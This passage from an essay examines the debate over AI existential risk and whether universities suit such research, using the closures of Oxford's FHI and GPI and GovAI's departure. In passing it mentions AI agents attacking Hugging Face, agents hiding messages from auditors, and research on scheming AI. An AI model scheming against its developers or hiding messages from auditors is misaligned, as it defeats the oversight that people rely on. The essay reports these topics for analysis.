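This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about other problems. It is much weaker evidence about how institutions divide their money and attention. Participants read a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards, whereas the critics are worried about years of news coverage. Survey participants can also be concerned about two problems at once, but a research council can't spend the same money on both biased software and rogue agents, and a parliamentary committee has limited time. As *Anthropomorphism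 in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments leave open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise, political agendas and what regulators pay attention to.

Swoboda and colleagues found little sign of distraction in the political evidence they examined. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Organisations that work on AI ethics continued to receive funding as interest in existential risk grew. But these examples can't rule out that AI ethics would have grown faster without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, because removing biased material from a model's training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

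The complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms doesn't fit Oxford itself very well. The Institute for Ethics in AI was recruiting while FHI couldn't fill its posts, so any such distraction at Oxford didn't come from a surplus of jobs in existential risk.

Critics may have a better case about tactics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public pressure for regulation, because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and can't easily connect extinction to their own lives. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Someone who wants strict rules on AI because they fear extinction may therefore do better to talk about unemployment, but the rules people then demand might do nothing about extinction.

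### Do the warnings serve AI companies?

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the May 2023 statement on extinction. Benzinga reported that Wachter called the statement a publicity stunt to attract funding. According to PYMNTS's *Oxford Professor Says AI Threat Is Bias, Discrimination, Environmental Impact*, she contrasted its "science fiction fantasy" with bias, discrimination and environmental damage, which she said were happening "right here, right now". *AI and the falling sky* raises a related worry about technology leaders' conflicts of interest when they lead public debates on ethics.

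The warnings might help a company in several ways. Investors may conclude that technology powerful enough to kill everyone must also be very valuable. Politicians may let the people who seem to understand the danger write the rules. And a company that talks about the distant future may face fewer questions about the recent effects of its products. Thorstad has also made this last point.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that warnings of existential risk did much to increase investment in AI or executives' influence over policy. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives already had great influence over policy, as they do in other industries. Tobacco and energy companies used their influence to play down the dangers of their products. Exaggerating the dangers of AI would be risky for AI companies,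 because frightened governments might regulate them more strictly. In 2024 whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop its employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which it would have had less reason to do if it wanted everyone to fear its technology.

These replies are persuasive about the warnings in general, but they don't clear every company. An executive can talk about extinction in ten years and still oppose a law that would cost money this year. Comparing what a company says with the rules it supports can show whether this is happening. Wachter's recent work helps with this because it covers what companies get from governments. In Computer Weekly, she lists tax breaks, direct funding, and cheap access to land, water and electricity, and argues that weaker laws on data protection and discrimination are also a subsidy. In *Rethinking EU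 AI policy*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) argue that public subsidies for AI should deliver real improvements in wellbeing.

A company's motives also don't show whether a danger is real. Bostrom wrote about superintelligence before OpenAI existed, and METR's researchers had no product to sell when they described the attack on Hugging Face. Floridi says that the last people to ask whether something is possible are those with financial reasons to say yes. That is sensible advice, and it applies equally to a company that says its agents are safe.

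### Joining the two concerns

Some researchers think the quarrel rests on a false choice. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does now can make other existential risks worse, even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. Suppose, for example, that false information from AI makes people less willing to follow public health advice. If that made Ord's figure of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics a tenth higher, it would add

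1/30 × 1/10 = 1/300

which is more than three times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. Nobody knows whether a tenth is realistic, and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* calls for estimates of the relative likelihoods. But someone who cares only about extinction would still have a reason to read Wachter's work on truthfulness.

People might also lose control of AI gradually, even if no AI system acts against them. If companies and governments keep replacing people with cheaper AI, officials may eventually depend on systems that they can't question or replace. A bank clerk who can't explain why a computer system rejected a loan application is a small example of this. Explanations like those Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed would help keep people in charge, but it is far easier to explain a loan decision usefully than an AI agent's plan with thousands of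 steps.

The two groups could most easily cooperate on inspection. Mittelstadt leads an OII project on auditing AI, and since the Hugging Face attack METR has called on companies to record incidents of misbehaviour and let independent researchers investigate the worst. The same law could give auditors access to a company's records for both kinds of inspection, but the auditors would need different skills. An auditor looking for discrimination compares thousands of ordinary decisions, while one looking for dangerous agents may be searching for a few messages the agents have tried to hide.

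## Is a university a good home for this research?

A university is a good home for work on AI risk that takes years and benefits from criticism by people who don't share its assumptions, but a worse one for a team that needs to hire quickly or advise governments at short notice. FHI tried to do both inside a philosophy faculty. The team that most needed to grow, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), left three years before the rest of the institute closed.

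### Four ways to house an institute

An institute's host and its source of money largely determine whom it can hire, for how long, and what its staff have to produce.

| | Grant-funded institute in a faculty | Institute with an endowment or very large gift | Teaching department | Independent non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | FHI, GPI | Institute for Ethics in AI, Uehiro Oxford Institute | Oxford Internet Institute | GovAI, Forethought |
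| Who controls hiring | The faculty, often with the division's approval | The faculty or division | The department, often with the division's approval | The director and board |
| Who controls money | The funder decides whether to give it, the faculty whether to spend it | The university, within the terms of the gift | The department and division | The board, within what donors allow |
| How long posts last | Usually two to four years | Permanent for some senior staff, fixed-term for postdocs | Permanent for many who teach | As long as donors keep giving |
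| What work it rewards | What the funder values, plus papers for anyone who wants an academic job | Scholarship on the donor's subject | Teaching and academic publications | Work that decision-makers and donors find useful |
| How it can fail | The funder leaves, or the faculty stops approving posts | The work drifts away from the donor's purpose | Student numbers fall | A major donor leaves, or donors' opinions narrow the research |

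FHI's short contracts were normal for Oxford. *Support for research staff* (2023), a report by the university staff union UCU, reported that 88% of Oxford's research staff were on fixed-term contracts, as were 96% at LSE. Oxford told Research Professional News that it was considering ways to reduce its figure, and the University of Oxford's *Concordat Action Plan 2025–2030* promises to rely less on consecutive fixed-term contracts. For now, though, most Oxford faculties could close a grant-funded institute the way the Faculty of Philosophy closed FHI, by letting the contracts run out.

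An endowment avoids this problem but pays for far fewer people. Suppose a researcher costs £45,000 a year, and a university can spend 4% of an endowment each year without shrinking it. One permanent post then requires

£45,000 / 0.04 = £1.125 million

At that price, the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy offered FHI in 2018 would have paid for about 12 researchers indefinitely, or almost 60 for five years. A funder who expects the most important decisions about AI to come within ten years will probably prefer the larger group, even though all of them will eventually need new jobs.

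A donor also can't be sure that an endowed post will produce the intended research, because a professor with a permanent post can change subject and the donor can do little about it. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post that urged researchers to make AI safety a respected academic field, predicted that if someone endowed a professorship in the safety of very advanced AI, the university would take the money, let its professors carry on as before, and add the words "AGI safety" to its press releases. That prediction is too cynical as a general rule.

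Secure funding seems to help an institute survive the loss of its director. Both Oxford institutes with large gifts have stayed open through a change of director, whereas GPI apparently never found a permanent replacement for Vivalt.

A teaching department has the most secure place in a university, but it depends on students. In 2024–25 universities in England and Northern Ireland recovered only two thirds of what their research cost, according to the Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026). Teaching without public funding, mostly of overseas students, brought in 47% more than it cost and helped to fill the gap. But the number of overseas students on taught postgraduate courses fell by 14.7% that year. A department that relies on master's courses, as the Oxford Internet Institute partly does, could lose income for reasons unrelated to its research.

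### Why GovAI left Oxford

Allan Dafoe, who worked on the international politics of AI, founded GovAI at FHI in 2018. Three years later DeepMind, Google's AI company, offered him a senior job. In its announcement, GovAI explained that the university would not let him hold both positions, and that GovAI could remain an Oxford research centre only if he did. The staff decided to set up an independent non-profit.

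GovAI had already been considering becoming a non-profit, because it expected much lower administrative overhead and more freedom to expand. By then, most of its members also worked at companies, think tanks or other universities, so being based at Oxford mattered less to them than it had at the start.

Sandberg says more bluntly that the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions. The announcement doesn't mention the hiring freeze, but there was reason to be tactful, since Ord and other FHI staff still needed the university's approval to help the new organisation. Ben Garfinkel, who became acting director, later wrote that leaving had given GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and running programmes. The freeze had restricted hiring and fundraising. These restrictions made leaving attractive, and Dafoe's job offer probably determined when GovAI left.

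A reader of the announcement saw a severe conflict of interest, because Dafoe was going to help lead GovAI while working for DeepMind, and GovAI studied how governments might regulate companies like DeepMind. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would not take part in the affected decisions, that it wanted a board without a majority from industry, government or academia, and that it did not accept money from private companies. Oxford had insisted on the separation this reader wanted when it refused the dual appointment, though GovAI didn't say why the university refused.

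GovAI raised $3.8 million in its first year outside Oxford. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it moved its British office from Oxford to London in April 2025 and ended that year with 40 full-time staff, about as many as FHI had at its peak.

Demand for advice on AI rose enormously after 2021, so independence doesn't fully explain this growth. Still, the governance team and FHI started in the same building, with the same main funder and overlapping staff. The governance team, which could hire freely, grew, while FHI shrank with much of its money unspent. This is good evidence that the hiring restrictions did real damage, though the evidence is weaker because the governance team also took some of FHI's best people with it.

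### What a university offers

Peer review makes researchers explain themselves to people outside their own circle. Those who study AI safety at non-profits and companies often skip it. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI researcher David Krueger asked some of them why they didn't publish in the usual places, and a common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

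Transformer also describes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted their animals to succeed and saw more in their behaviour than was there. A small group of people who all expect AI to be dangerous could make the same mistake with a chatbot, and a referee who doesn't share that expectation is more likely to notice.

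Reviewing is slow, however. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Reviewers in computer science are also overworked, and some now hand the job to ChatGPT. These complaints have less force in philosophy, where a three-month delay matters little to a question such as whether a small chance of enormous value should guide our decisions.

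Journals also affect which questions people choose. *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that writing papers forces researchers to turn vague worries into concrete problems. Another commenter replied that academics would choose problems they could solve quickly with current systems and neglect the central difficulty. Thornley's work on shutdown suggests that researchers at a university can make a problem concrete and still address the central difficulty, since he began with a general worry about control and turned it into theorems and then experiments. But he was at an institute that aimed to protect such work from ordinary academic pressures.

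Academic freedom matters most when research reaches conclusions its funder dislikes. GPI employed Thorstad while he argued that reducing existential risk is worth much less than longtermists think, although its largest known funder cared a great deal about existential risk. Researchers at companies have less protection. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything that might look bad, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. A non-profit could protect its researchers as well as GPI did, but only if its board chose to.

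A university's independence from AI companies is easy to overstate. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' gifts to universities with those of tobacco companies. *Big Tech Companies Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information* (2022) reports Abdalla and Abdalla's estimate that 58% of the AI ethics faculty they studied, at MIT, Toronto, Stanford and Berkeley, had received money from large technology companies.

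In one of Abdalla and Abdalla's tobacco examples, Imperial Tobacco stopped sponsoring an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring criminal charges against a chain of pharmacies for selling tobacco to a minor. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that technology companies are deliberately trying to influence academics, but they think the companies' money distorts research anyway, because people who need another grant avoid annoying the funder.

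GovAI's rule against company money was therefore stricter than the practice of many academics in AI ethics. But GovAI has other connections to AI companies. It advises them on their safety policies, and some of its fellows go on to work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Someone who hopes to be hired by a company may be as reluctant to criticise it as someone who hopes for a grant from it. A tenured professor who wants neither is freer to criticise the company, which is the best argument for keeping some of this research in universities.

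### What a university costs

Oxford's philosophers had little experience of employing research staff on the scale FHI wanted. The University of Oxford counts about 4,000 researchers on outside funding, of whom 2,852 are in medical sciences and 143 in the humanities. FHI's 40 staff would have equalled more than a quarter of the humanities total and about one-seventieth of the medical total. A medical department with hundreds of researchers on grants has people who process contracts like FHI's full-time. The small number of such researchers in the humanities would help explain why the faculty was short of administrators, even if nobody disliked FHI.

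Overheads may have made the shortage worse. These are costs a university can't assign to one project, such as buildings, libraries and payroll staff. Coefficient Giving's (formerly Open Philanthropy's) *Policy on Indirect Costs* caps universities' overhead charges at 10% of a project's direct costs.

The University of Cambridge's *Briefing note*, with figures from 2019, gives an idea of how far 10% goes. Cambridge put the overheads of one full-time researcher in an office at £65,746 a year. In the note's worked example, the researcher costs £45,000 a year to employ. A funder with a 10% limit would pay

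£45,000 × 0.10 = £4,500

towards the £65,746. Cambridge normally keeps 80% of a charity's overhead payments centrally and passes 20% to the department, which would get £900. For 40 researchers the department would receive £36,000 a year, roughly enough for one administrator.

These are Cambridge's rates, and Open Philanthropy's rules may have been different when it funded FHI. The £65,746 is also an average across the university. One more philosopher adds little to the cost of running the library, so the university's real loss is smaller than you would calculate from the average. A grant can also pay for administrators directly. Still, a head of department could reasonably see a large grant from a generous foundation as a burden, even if the researchers who won it welcome the money.

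Charitable funding in general doesn't cover the full cost of research. The Office for Students found that universities recover 55.8% of the cost of research for British charities and 76.5% for industry, a category that includes overseas charities. A foundation that wants a faculty to welcome its institute could pay higher overheads, or pay for several administrators and let the faculty choose them. Either would probably be cheaper than leaving millions of pounds unspent.

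Academic norms are harder to overcome with money. A faculty judges a candidate partly by papers in its own discipline, so an engineer who can build a pandemic forecast, or a former civil servant who understands regulation, may look unqualified. *Leadership challenges of strategic research centres in relation to degree of institutionalisation* (Blomquist, Agrell and Sandahl, 2016) identified relations with faculties and senior managers as one of the main difficulties for people who run research centres. The study was not about existential risk, which suggests that FHI's trouble with its host was an extreme case of a common problem.

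An institute that belongs to one faculty also has nowhere to appeal that faculty's decisions. When the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring, FHI could look for a new host, and it did approach the physics department, but no other host was obliged to take it.

### Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The closest comparison outside Oxford is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded it in 2012. Like FHI, it studies risks from AI, biology and other technologies, and it has relied on grants and donations. It was still open when Oxford closed FHI.

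In its early years, Cambridge housed the centre in CRASSH, which hosts work across the arts, humanities and social sciences. Nobody there would have expected an institute on pandemics and AI to resemble a philosophy department. Price and Rees were also among the best-known professors at Cambridge, and Rees had been president of the Royal Society. They knew how to deal with a university, and administrators had reason to listen to them.

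So a university can host this kind of research for more than a decade. The comparison can't show which of Cambridge's advantages mattered most. A host used to several disciplines would have solved FHI's problem over senior hires from other fields, while better-connected leaders might have ended the freeze without a change of host. The Cambridge centre was also smaller than FHI at its peak, so it put less strain on its administrators.

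### The risks of leaving

A non-profit that studies AI risk usually depends on a few donors who know one another. GovAI's first funders outside Oxford were Open Philanthropy, Tallinn, two funds connected with effective altruism or long-term risk, and an anonymous donor. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.) If Coefficient Giving's staff decide that a line of research isn't worth supporting, researchers who disagree may have trouble finding another funder.

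But FHI and GPI depended on Open Philanthropy even while they were at Oxford, so leaving a university doesn't create this problem, though it does remove some job security. A philosopher with a permanent lectureship can write about an unfashionable risk without a grant, whereas a non-profit's employee will lose the job when the money stops.

Non-profits can also get outside criticism if they want it. In 2025 Luca Righetti of GovAI estimated how much AI could increase the risk of bioterrorism. In one scenario, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave similar central estimates, though they were all very uncertain. That is more scrutiny than many journal articles get. However, GovAI arranged the review, and an organisation that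 chooses its own reviewers can choose friendly ones or skip review altogether.

The lack of doctoral students is a more lasting difference. As a non-profit, GovAI can't award degrees, so it trains people through three-month fellowships and one-year visiting posts. Its fellowships received 18,000 applications in 2025 for about 80 places (its annual report gives both 74 and 81). About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish, and some of the others go on to graduate school.

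Three months is enough to write a policy paper and meet people who are hiring, but not to learn to prove theorems about shutdown or run a careful survey, so non-profits still depend on universities for people with these skills. Universities bear most of the cost of training research students, recovering only 44.2% of it. If everyone who could supervise a thesis on AI risk moved to a non-profit, the non-profits would eventually run short of recruits.

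A mixed arrangement would avoid some of these problems. A professor can supervise doctoral students at a university and also work with a non-profit that hires programmers, answers governments' questions and pays for conferences. When GovAI left Oxford, it expected most of its collaborators to remain employed elsewhere, and Vivalt similarly planned to spread GPI's influence through researchers at other universities. Such a network loses less when one faculty turns hostile, but it needs enough professors with secure jobs who want to take part.

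### How much can two closures prove?

Oxford closed two institutes on related subjects within 16 months, so it is tempting to conclude that universities are bad homes for this research. Suppose half of all grant-funded institutes close within twenty years whatever they study, and that 80% would close if universities were especially bad for research on existential risk. If FHI and GPI were independent cases, the chance that both would close is

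0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

on the first assumption and

0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

on the second. The closures would then favour the second by about 2.6 to 1. But the two institutes shared a faculty, a main funder and a connection to effective altruism. If whatever closed one was bound to close the other, they count as a single case, and the ratio falls to 0.8/0.5, or 1.6 to 1.

Either ratio is weak evidence. A similar institute would have a 50% chance of lasting the full twenty years on the first assumption and a 20% chance on the second, so one that did last would cancel out even the stronger ratio. Cambridge's centre isn't yet old enough to count fully, but its survival so far is evidence in the same direction. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate that one or two well-documented cases elsewhere would be as informative as everything that happened to these two institutes.

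Other universities have closed research centres for reasons that have nothing to do with the subject:

| Possible explanation | A case elsewhere | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The university needed to save money | Brighton closed seven research centres in 2023 | Centres on unrelated subjects close at the same time |
| A funder changed its plans | Glasgow's public health unit lost its core funding | Centres with the same funder close at several universities |
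| Nobody suitable succeeded the director | One Penn State college lists this as a reason to close centres | Closures follow directors' departures, even at centres with money |
| The centre didn't fit the university's priorities | Duke closed three of 27 centres after a review | Centres with few links to students and faculty close more often |
| One faculty was a poor host | FHI, according to its staff | Similar centres survive in other faculties or with hosts outside them |

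Brighton's closures came with £17 million of cuts and more than 100 lost jobs. *Academics hatch plan to save disbanded research centre* (Times Higher Education, 2023) reported that staff at a history centre there considered carrying on as an independent organisation, much as GovAI had done. Cost-cutting is a poor explanation for FHI's closure, since FHI brought in its own funding, unless administering it cost the faculty more than it received in overheads. GPI's finances are too unclear to rule out cost-cutting there.

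The Glasgow unit shows the risk of relying on one funder. According to the union quoted by Chemistry World, the unit and two others failed to win money under the Medical Research Council's new funding model, and 80 staff faced redundancy. Something similar may have happened to GPI, because a university rarely replaces a large grant from its own funds. This explanation would be much more likely if other academic groups that relied on Open Philanthropy also lost their grants in 2024 or 2025.

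Penn State's College of Health and Human Development warns its centres that it may close them if a director leaves without an adequate succession plan. This reason for closure fits GPI better than FHI, whose founder was still in charge when it closed. It would be easy to check whether centres at other universities close after a director leaves, because directors' departures are usually public.

The most useful comparison is Duke University's *Evaluation of Interdisciplinary Research Centers Results in Sunsetting of Three Units*, which lists five criteria: contact with faculty and students, strategic priority, quality of research, long-term prospects and reasonable administrative demands. One of the three centres Duke closed, on the biology and demography of ageing, had many peer-reviewed papers and a major federal grant. Good publications evidently don't guarantee that a centre will stay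 open, which makes GPI's closure less surprising.

FHI would probably have scored badly on administrative demands and on contact with the rest of its faculty, even if a review had rated its research highly. But Duke published its criteria and had a committee of academics apply them. If Oxford had done the same, outsiders could now tell whether FHI fell short of the usual standards or was held to special ones.

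To settle the question, a researcher could list every grant-funded research centre that opened at a dozen universities after 2000, with its subject, host, funders, directors and closing date. If centres on existential risk close about as often as centres of similar size on ageing or public health, the problem is grant funding. If they close more often only when a single-discipline faculty hosts them, future institutes should choose a different host. If they close more often whatever the host, even when they have money and a director, universities are a bad home for this research.

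There may be too few centres on existential risk for a firm answer, but new ones will provide more cases. One is the LSE group that continues some of GPI's work. If its first postdocs start on time, LSE will have to find more money or let their posts end in 2031.
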